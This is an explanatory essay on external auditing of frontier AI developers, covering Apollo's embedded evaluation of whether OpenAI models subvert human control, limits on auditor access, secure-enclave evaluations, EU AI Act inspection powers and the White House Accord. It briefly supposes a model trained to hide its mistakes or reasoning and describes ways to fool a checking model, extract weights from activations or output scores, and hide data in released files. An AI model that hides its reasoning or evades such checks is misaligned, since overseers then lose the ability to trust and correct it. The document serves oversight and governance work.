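According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The first report will cover the training claim, and the second will cover the other three.

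Suppose Apollo finds that one stage of training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove transcripts and details of the reward, because a competitor could use them to learn how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove the finding just because it is unfavourable. If Apollo has to cut evidence, it can explain how the cuts affect its conclusion and how well readers can assess it.

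This protects the conclusion better than the evidence for it. If OpenAI dislikes a finding, it can still ask Apollo to remove the supporting evidence, as long as that evidence really is confidential. Apollo's readers could then be in the same position as readers of METR's November report on Anthropic.

The rule for conversations with employees is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks in August. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can look for other evidence, such as a gap in the monitor's logs, and publish what it establishes independently. Otherwise it needs a company attestation, in which OpenAI formally confirms that the statement is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

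The rule has a good purpose, because an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, while an attestation commits the company to the claim. A false attestation would embarrass OpenAI much more than an employee's mistaken remark. But the rule also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm evidence against itself. A refusal is hard to interpret too, since the engineer may have been wrong, or right about something OpenAI wants to keep secret. Readers can learn more from several refusals on one subject than from a single one, so Apollo's reports will be most useful if they say what each refusal concerned.

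Asking for an attestation can also expose the source. If only three people knew that the monitor was off, OpenAI would know from Apollo's request that one of them had talked. Apollo can reduce this risk by searching the records first and asking OpenAI only if it finds nothing.

Apollo has the right to describe its limits, which is an improvement over the contracts that made their own terms confidential. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. It will also list the questions it could not assess.

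### Employee-level access, promised and delivered

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12 to give independent evaluators employee-level access, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for the same access, citing the Hugging Face incident. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted what it calls "scoped rules of access".

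Critics say OpenAI has broken its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx values interviews because employees point out what outsiders have missed.

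OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors may ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. In its announcement, OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling commitments made under the White House Accord and, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's separate pledge.

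The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's point about standards is weaker than it sounds, since people had already published detailed proposals. Transluce will document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, whereas the pilots last six weeks and four months.

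An assessor with narrow access, who reads only the records of one training run, can leak fewer secrets, and OpenAI can prepare those records properly. METR will also see far more of that run than it saw of GPT-5.6 Sol's training in June. But an assessor with a set subject is unlikely to find a problem that nobody at OpenAI thought to include. An outsider would come across one by reading Slack or talking freely to staff.

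### Three firings and two accounts

The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed the newspaper's account on October 1 that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

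The researchers answered with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. On October 9, OpenAI said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't explain what the researchers had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

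Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, and gave no further details. He says "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep advanced models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

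These accounts don't directly contradict each other. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and he could still have told METR something he didn't have permission to share. Outsiders can't tell whether he did without knowing what he told METR and which rule covered it.

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the firings expose the risks of self-policing. The reason for the firings is disputed, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI punishes people for raising safety concerns. They are better evidence of a narrower problem, that the company under investigation can dismiss the employee who deals with its investigators, and the public has only the company's account of what that employee did wrong.

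The researchers' letter warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking freely about safety. Nobody has measured this effect, but Apollo's team will depend on conversations with staff who know that a colleague lost his job after dealing with an outside evaluator.

### When staff may speak to an auditor

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI decides who may speak to the assessors. If an employee who isn't on its approved list approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, NPR reported. An employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing therefore can't safely go to the assessors.

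Korbak was already an official contact, so a list of approved people would not have prevented the dispute over him. By his account, OpenAI objected to how he communicated, so approved staff also need to know what they may share. Without clear limits, sensible employees will withhold anything they are unsure about, and the auditor may never learn what to ask for.

OpenAI's whistleblower rules help only in part. The company recognises employees' right to report to government agencies and runs an anonymous hotline, but it distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff to report misconduct, including violations of security policies. The policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, which subject experts and senior leaders review. AIWI, a group that works on AI whistleblowing, welcomed this category but could not tell whether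 the experts come from outside the company.

These channels lead to OpenAI itself or to the government, not to an outside auditor such as METR. If an engineer tells METR about a failed safeguard and includes too much technical detail, OpenAI could treat the message as a safety concern or as a security violation, and the engineer wouldn't know which until afterwards. Bank employees are better protected, because federal law forbids banks from firing someone for telling a banking agency about a possible violation of the law.

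A company could remove much of the uncertainty before an audit begins by telling staff they may answer any question within the audit's scope, except about a short written list of secrets that the auditor doesn't need. An employee who was unsure could ask a named official and rely on the written answer. The company could still remove secrets from the auditor's report, so it would have less reason to screen every conversation. Some risk would remain, because the auditors would remember what they heard.

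The company should also not be the only judge of whether an employee shared too much. OpenAI already sends disputes over Transluce's redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, and it could have the same committee review any dismissal over a disclosure to an auditor. That would have given Korbak a hearing outside the management that fired him. It would have helped Balesni less if the material he shared went to other companies, since they, unlike an auditor, have commercial uses for OpenAI's secrets.

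## Running an audit inside sealed hardware

Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders see secrets, then rely on contracts, redactions and discretion to stop those secrets from spreading. A company could instead let a program examine the model. The auditor writes the program, the company supplies the weights, and both go into a computer that neither side can look into while it runs. The auditor's staff never handle the weights, and the computer outputs only results that both sides have agreed to release.

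### How a processor keeps secrets from its owner

The operator of an ordinary computer can read everything in its memory. They can also run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back made-up results. A trusted execution environment (TEE), often called a secure enclave, makes both much harder.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how an enclave works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. Whenever someone starts an enclave, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays in hardware that no software can read, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. An administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

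Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Nvidia has extended the protection to its recent GPUs. It covers weights, activations, prompts and answers, both in the GPU's memory and on the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The slowdown is usually small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it at under 7 percent for an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one.

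Encryption doesn't show which program is running, so the chip also produces a hardware attestation, a signed statement identifying the software. As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing one character of the file completely changes the hash. The chip signs the hashes with a private key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key, so anyone can check that the statement came from a genuine chip. The person checking also sends a random number for the chip to include in the statement, so the operator can't reuse an old one made before someone changed the software.

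A matching hash proves only that the machine is running a particular file, which could still contain code that leaks the weights. Ideally the source code is public, and anyone can rebuild it and get a file with the same hash. Reviewers can then read the code and look for ways for data to get out, such as remote login. They can't do this for the lowest layer, the chip maker's firmware, because its code is secret, so both sides have to trust the chip maker.

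### The Gemini pilot

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of this kind in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The non-profit institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute audited Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google DeepMind model from 2025.

AVERI took its prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had ever processed them. An auditor who sends such prompts through a company's normal interface reveals them to the company. Bucknall and colleagues had complained that existing methods of outside evaluation protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

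First, one party starts an enclave on a rented machine. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it. Both sides then request signed hashes from the chip and compare them with those of the software they expect. If their programs have to work together, either side can upload a dummy model or dummy questions so that the other can write and debug its code.

Google then sends in the weights and AVERI sends in the prompts, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes another safeguard a company can add. The company stores the weights encrypted, and a separate service releases the key only to an enclave whose attestation matches.

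Each side must approve the other's code before anything runs. The program then runs the prompts through the model and releases the results to whichever side they have agreed on. AVERI received the model's answers, and its staff judged them. Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, a non-profit, develops PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange.

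Each side's code may contain trade secrets, so PySyft lets a party redact parts of its code as long as the redacted parts use only functions from an approved list. A function that adds two tables of numbers could be on the list, because it can't send anything over a network.

Google couldn't fully meet this condition because Gemini depends on proprietary functions that were too difficult to replace for the pilot. As a result, AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that it stuck to the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

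Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose all these gaps. The gaps matter more to AVERI than to Google. Google owned the model, the cloud and the checking service, so its weights were never at much risk. AVERI's prompts were safer than they would have been in Google's normal interface, but their secrecy still depended partly on Google's honesty. The pilot also gave AVERI only black-box access, meaning that AVERI saw the model's answers but not its internals.

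### Measuring activations in an enclave

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a way to examine a model's internals too. The method is meant to find problems that prompts can't reliably expose, such as abilities the model suppresses and dangerous knowledge the developer tried and failed to remove.

The design puts two layers of software on top of the sealed hardware. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" lets the auditor request a standard set of measurements without access to the raw weights. An egress pipeline controls what leaves the enclave and limits how much of the model anyone could extract. According to the paper, the hardware is ready for use, but the measurement interface still has to be built and tested. The paper describes three ways to deploy the system, which differ in whom each side has to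 trust.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has run a trial of a similar design. It gives auditors four kinds of measurement:

- Activation capture records the model's internal numbers as it works.
- Steering changes those numbers to see whether the model's behaviour changes too.
- Expert-routing analysis shows which of the model's specialised parts handled each piece of text.
- Input gradients show how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the answer.

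Alejandro Tlaie, who works on the project, was less confident in this approach a year earlier. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) preferred auditors to work on the company's premises but thought this was not yet feasible. They were also unsure whether TEEs could handle models with billions of parameters. The 2026 trial ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs.

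*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that sealing the hardware slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7 percent in normal use and by 33.4 percent with the measuring software attached. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform. Normally a GPU records the hundreds of operations needed to produce one token (a word or part of a word) and replays them with a single instruction. The measuring software can't work during a replay, so the main processor has to send every instruction separately over the encrypted link.

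These percentages compare sealed and unsealed machines running in the same mode. They leave out the cost of switching to the slower mode. The timings below appear to come from a second model:

| Mode | Unsealed | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 0.445 s | 0.494 s |
| With measuring software | 1.567 s | 2.168 s |

The sealed audit took 4.9 times as long as normal use on an unsealed machine (2.168 ÷ 0.445). Most of the slowdown comes from the measuring software, which makes even an unsealed machine 3.5 times slower. This would be too slow for serving customers, but an auditor who runs a few thousand prompts can easily wait. McCann-Sayles and Verma say a redesign could remove some of the delay by using the slow mode only for the layers under examination, but they leave this for future work.

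The software also limits what auditors can study. According to *vLLM-Lens*, the paper introducing the library that Pour Demain used, the library currently works only with the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and updates. Auditors who want to study how a particular component works have to extend the library or use other tools.

### What each release would reveal

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's activations look different when it lies. The auditor runs the model on honest and dishonest transcripts totalling a million tokens, and records the activations at one layer. The layer produces 16,384 numbers for each token, and each number takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes:

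16,384 × 2 = 32,768 bytes, or 32 kilobytes, per token

32,768 × 1,000,000 ≈ 33 gigabytes in total

The auditor's program then trains a simple classifier inside the enclave. The classifier multiplies each of the 16,384 numbers by its own weight, adds up the results, and outputs "lie" if the total is above a threshold. The classifier takes up 32 kilobytes. The program tests it on new transcripts and calculates how often it is right.

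| What leaves the enclave | Size | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | 33 gigabytes | The model's internal width, and material for imitating it |
| The classifier | 32 kilobytes | The width, and the pattern that marks a lie |
| Its accuracy | A few bytes | How well the classifier works |

The raw activations are dangerous to release. A competitor could learn more by training another model to reproduce them than by using the answers alone. Activations can also expose weights directly. Many steps in a model multiply a list of numbers by a fixed table of weights. If the lists before and after such a step each have 16,384 numbers, someone with 16,384 independent input lists and the matching output lists can solve for the whole table of about 268 million weights, apart from rounding errors. The two sets of lists together take up only 1.1 gigabytes.

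The classifier is of little use to an outsider who doesn't have the model. But the company could use it to train a model whose lies the classifier no longer catches, so the auditor may want to keep it secret from the company. A dishonest auditor could also hide the company's training settings in the classifier file, which has room for 16 copies of a 2-kilobyte table of them. A reviewer who sees only a list of numbers may not notice, so the reviewer has to check the program that produced the file.

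The accuracy score reveals the least, but it can mislead. If only 5 percent of the transcripts contain lies, a classifier that always answers "honest" is right 95 percent of the time. The auditor should also release how many lies the classifier caught, how many it missed and how many false alarms it raised. These counts add only a few bytes.

A cap on everything that leaves can provide a mathematical guarantee. If an auditor could guess a secret with probability *p* before the audit, and the audit releases *B* bits, the probability afterwards is at most

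2^*B* × *p*

This protects weights well but know-how poorly. If the company used one of 1,000 equally likely training methods, ten yes-or-no answers could be enough to identify it, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so someone still has to review the questions. *B* also has to include everything else the auditor can observe, such as how long the job took.

### The 2024 attack on output probabilities

In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the rank calculation to find the internal width of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public interface. They also recovered the whole final table of weights, up to a mathematical transformation, from two smaller OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20.

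OpenAI's interface showed scores for only the few most likely next words. But customers could raise the score of any word they chose, so the researchers raised different words in turn and pieced together the full lists of scores. They warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack much harder.

An auditor's program can use the full lists of scores inside an enclave as long as the lists stay there. To find a width of 16,384 by this method, an outsider would need more than 16,384 lists with more than 16,384 scores in each, or at least 537 megabytes at 2 bytes per score. A 10-megabyte cap on data leaving the enclave would prevent that. But anyone who obtained a single activation list could find the same width by counting the numbers in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say companies need separate defences against people who reconstruct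 a model from its outputs, because those outputs leave the enclave legitimately.

### The auditor in a box

A TEE can also hold a company's confidential records. In an "auditor in a box", a language model that the company and the auditor have both inspected reads those records and returns only a verdict. The two sides might agree to ask whether any training run in September rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning. They sign a plan that fixes the wording of the question, the records and the permitted answers. The language model could read millions of transcripts, and a simple filter would let out one bit, "yes" or "no".

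A confidentiality agreement can't make a human auditor forget a valuable training method after reading about it, but sealed hardware can be wiped after every question.

The model may get the answer wrong, though. A company that receives a false "yes" can submit more evidence inside the box and ask for a second verdict. A false "no" goes unchallenged, because the company has no reason to complain and the auditor doesn't know about the mistake. The company can also download the same model, find wording that reliably fools it, and plant that wording in the records. If the auditor used a secret model instead, the company would have to trust a model it couldn't inspect, which could be designed to leak information through false verdicts.

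The company could also leave out the incriminating records. An embedded evaluator can reduce this risk by finding out which questions are worth asking, connecting the box to the company's live systems, and returning regularly to check the connection. Researchers have published an open-source prototype of the box that runs on real sealed hardware, but it is a demonstration and not yet a finished auditing tool.

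### Guarded rooms

An older proposal relies on walls and guards. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish made it in response to the January 2024 leak of a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Reports suggested that Mistral had shared the model with a few partner companies and that an employee of one of them leaked it. An auditor with a copy of a model's weights could leak them in the same way.

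One proposal is for auditors to work in the kind of secure room that intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry use. Visitors hand over their phones at the door, armed guards watch the building, and staff search regularly for hidden devices. Inside, auditors can examine whatever they like. A cheaper version gives them a laptop without working ports that connects only to the company's research system. The proposal leaves open how much this would slow auditors down, whether by a fifth or by a factor of ten.

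| | Guarded room | Auditor's program in a TEE | Auditor in a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what reads the secrets | A person | A program both sides approved | A language model both sides know |
| How to follow up a surprise | Look further at once | Get a new program approved | Agree on a new question |
| What can leak | Anything a person can remember | Whatever the approved output contains | Usually one bit per question |
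| Whom or what to trust | The auditor | The chip maker, the host and the code reviewers | The same, and the model's judgement |

### Physical attacks and forged attestations

Engineers designed TEEs mainly to stop software attacks, including those by a dishonest administrator. Researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a machine can sometimes extract its secret keys. Someone who steals an attestation key can sign a false statement about what software the machine is running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a trade-off in which chip makers gave up resistance to physical attacks to keep the slowdown small.

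In an AI audit, the machine will often be in a data center owned by the developer or its cloud partner. The developer already has the weights, so an attack there mainly threatens the auditor, who could have secret tests stolen or receive a forged attestation. If the auditor hosts the machine, the weights are at risk instead.

Defenders of the approach can reply that tampering takes skill and may leave traces. The two sides could put the machine in a building that neither controls, with locked cages, cameras and tamper sensors. This would bring back some of the physical security of a guarded room, now to protect the computer. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology can't secure a whole system on its own, and advises customers to use it only if the expected security benefits exceed the development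 costs.

Someone can also cheat without touching the hardware. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points to settings that change how a program behaves but don't affect its hash. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed this danger when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service. Gloria Z thinks such gaps in the hash may be the most likely way for these systems to fail. Reviewers can prevent this by making sure the hash covers every setting that matters, which is tedious but much easier than inspecting a chip.

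### Is it the model that customers use?

An attestation covers one enclave. The operator can start a second enclave on the same machine with a different model, as Gloria Z notes, and neither enclave can see the other. Customers wouldn't necessarily notice, because companies may switch between checkpoints, use compressed versions when demand is high, or update a model without announcing it, as Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford explained in a talk summarised in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*.

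The auditor could record a hash of the weights it tested, and the company could run its public service in enclaves that report the same hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) takes this approach, with a public registry of audit results that users can check against the system they are talking to. The hash has to cover the weights in the form the model runs in. If the company compresses the model after calculating the hash, two models that behave differently could have the same hash.

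*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes proving a model's version as technically feasible and commercially useful. Anthropic has promised a prototype that would tie each answer to a specific set of weights. Such proof would not reveal a model that a company runs internally without telling the auditor. To find one, auditors would have to account for all the company's chips, for example by comparing their power use with the work the company has declared.

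### Fixed programs and open questions

An auditor who sees an odd result usually wants to try something else straight away. *INTCC* (2026) explains that this is hard in an enclave because attestation confirms what the machine was running at the start, but can't be used to approve in advance whatever an analyst decides to do next. If every follow-up needs a new code review, auditors will ask fewer questions, and the company can guess from each new program what they suspect.

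The interface in the ICML design could ease this problem. The company would approve a set of measurements once, instead of approving each program, and the auditor could combine them freely while the egress pipeline controlled the output. This is closer to how researchers work. However, the company would lose some protection, because each answer may help the auditor choose a more revealing next question.

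Even a very flexible interface won't show an auditor why the company dropped a test or reveal a problem that nobody wrote down, so auditors will still have to interview staff. Sealed hardware is most useful once the auditor has a precise question that the company would otherwise refuse to answer.

### What works today

The Gemini pilot grew out of a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had a secret to lose, whereas by 2026 both the model and the tests were secret. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the 2024 evaluation ran in under two hours.

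| Project | Status | Tried on |
|---|---|---|
| Double-blind evaluation | Pilots completed | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Pour Demain's measurements | Trial completed | Open models |
| *Attestable Audits* | Prototype | Amazon's Nitro Enclaves |
| ICML measurement interface | Design | – |
| Auditor in a box | Prototype | Example plans |

Other proposals would change the hardware or the rules for using it. The security company OPAQUE has published a standard that would lock weights to approved machines, but its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes purpose-built devices that could prove that a company ran certain tests at regular intervals during training.

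The same technology is spreading faster as a way to protect customers' prompts. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service, Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. That same month, OpenRouter, which passes prompts on to many AI companies, disconnected three providers after the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. One of the three apparently runs only TEE-based services. This case doesn't show whether the hardware, the software or something else failed, but customers shouldn't treat the label "TEE" as proof of security.

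Size is still a problem for the most powerful models. The Gemini pilot needed one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The eight GPUs in Pour Demain's trial have about 1.1 terabytes in total, but the weights of the largest models take up several terabytes. A company would have to spread such a model across several machines and seal the connections between them too. In May, the AViD account described current systems as generally unsuitable for this.

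*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems people could build and those they have built. The size of the audits explains only part of this gap, since many useful audits would fit on one machine. Trask and colleagues found that the time people spent on legal agreements and code review had replaced computing power as the main bottleneck.

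## Inspection powers in the EU AI Act and in US rules

A company that doesn't want an audit can refuse to put its model in an enclave or to let METR in. Refusing is harder when a public authority has the legal power to demand access. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had that power since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The United States has no federal equivalent and relies on companies' promises and a few state laws.

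### What the Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The rules are stricter for the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety or society. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can begin by asking a company for the technical documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to check whether the company is obeying the law. The Commission must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline.

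Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can do so when the documents aren't enough to determine whether the company is complying, or when a scientific panel that advises the Commission formally warns of a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

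Source code reveals little about a model's behaviour, which depends on the weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, clarifies that access can also include the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. This access can match or exceed what the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, so a company can't comply by providing a connection too slow to use.

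The same regulation lets the Commission make a company switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This keeps test questions secret from the company, which required an enclave in the Gemini pilot. But without those logs, the company couldn't tell which expert had copied a file. Investigators caught Cheng Yi Liang, the FDA chemist, partly by checking which files he had opened. The Commission could keep its own log, but the regulation doesn't explicitly require one.

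Neither article mentions interviews with staff or visits to a company's offices. The Commission can send written questions under Article 91, but the company's lawyers will probably help write the answers. Bank examiners, by contrast, can question a bank's officers under oath.

The Act's inspection powers may also not cover models that a company uses only internally. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's internal research model, which was behind much of the Hugging Face break-in, may well fall under this exception, at least until OpenAI releases some version of it.

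### Secrecy duties and the choice of experts

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it properly, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union binds EU officials to secrecy even after they leave their jobs, and the July regulation applies the same duty to appointed experts. Neither Article 78 nor the treaty sets a penalty for a leak. The Commission can discipline its staff and dismiss an expert, and national law may allow a prosecution, but these consequences are less definite than the five years in prison that American census researchers can face.

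Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to assess the expert's information security and consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, or has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't bar experts who have had such contracts. Barring them would exclude many of the most experienced candidates, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all have recent agreements with OpenAI. The company under evaluation can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

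The Commission also has more control over redactions than METR does. Anthropic decided for itself which evidence to cut from METR's November report. In formal proceedings, the Commission can make a company justify each claim of secrecy and briefly describe each passage it wants to hide. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so, but it must first give the company one week to object. If it still decides to disclose, it must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week, which gives the company a little time to go to court.

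A company facing a fine can see the evidence against it, but some of that evidence may contain another company's secrets. For example, a business that built a product on the model may have sent the Commission internal documents with a complaint. The accused company's staff will receive redacted copies. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has named in advance can read the full documents, and sometimes they must do so on the Commission's premises. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, the Commission must be told and assured that the person no longer has the documents. The New York order in the authors' cases against OpenAI has no such requirement.

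### Fines and interim orders

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently refuses access to a model, ignores a request for documents, or supplies incorrect or misleading information. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that gives

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

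The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Each request for documents or access restarts this period, usually up to a limit of ten years. In urgent cases, if there appears to be an infringement that could cause serious harm, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings and even keep a model off the market, which an auditor invited by the company cannot do.

It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers since August. The July regulation doesn't require it to announce a request, an evaluation or the opening of proceedings, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is investigating. A fine within the first four months would be surprisingly quick, because the detailed rules on evaluations took effect only on August 10 and a company must have at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings.

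### The Code of Practice

The AI Act leaves many practical details to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, signatories should have independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. A company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a company little reason to search hard.

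Under the Code, evaluators should get adequate time, information and access, including, where appropriate, activations, gradients, raw reasoning text and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They need relevant expertise, appropriate security procedures and, if they will see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect them. The Code doesn't specify how strong their security must be, so a company could limit access by setting a standard that a small non-profit can't meet, or carelessly accept very weak security.

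The chapter is more precise about research after a model's release. Signatories should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access, and may not train models on the evaluators' tests without permission. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as respecting users' private data, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's older contracts gave the company much more control.

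### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The document is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection:

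- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed

Nothing in the Accord enforces these promises. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might sue one that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, but it already had that power before the Accord.

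Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also doesn't define who may audit, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls and give that firm a narrow assignment. Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. METR's terms at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI are very different, and either could probably satisfy the Accord.

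On December 3 the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by January 31. Auditors may therefore be hired a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the Accord as nonbinding.

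The government has also asked to test models itself. An executive order in June invited companies to give it early access, with a 30-day review period, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order explicitly creates no licensing or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that "no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong", as quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*.

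### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report on each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

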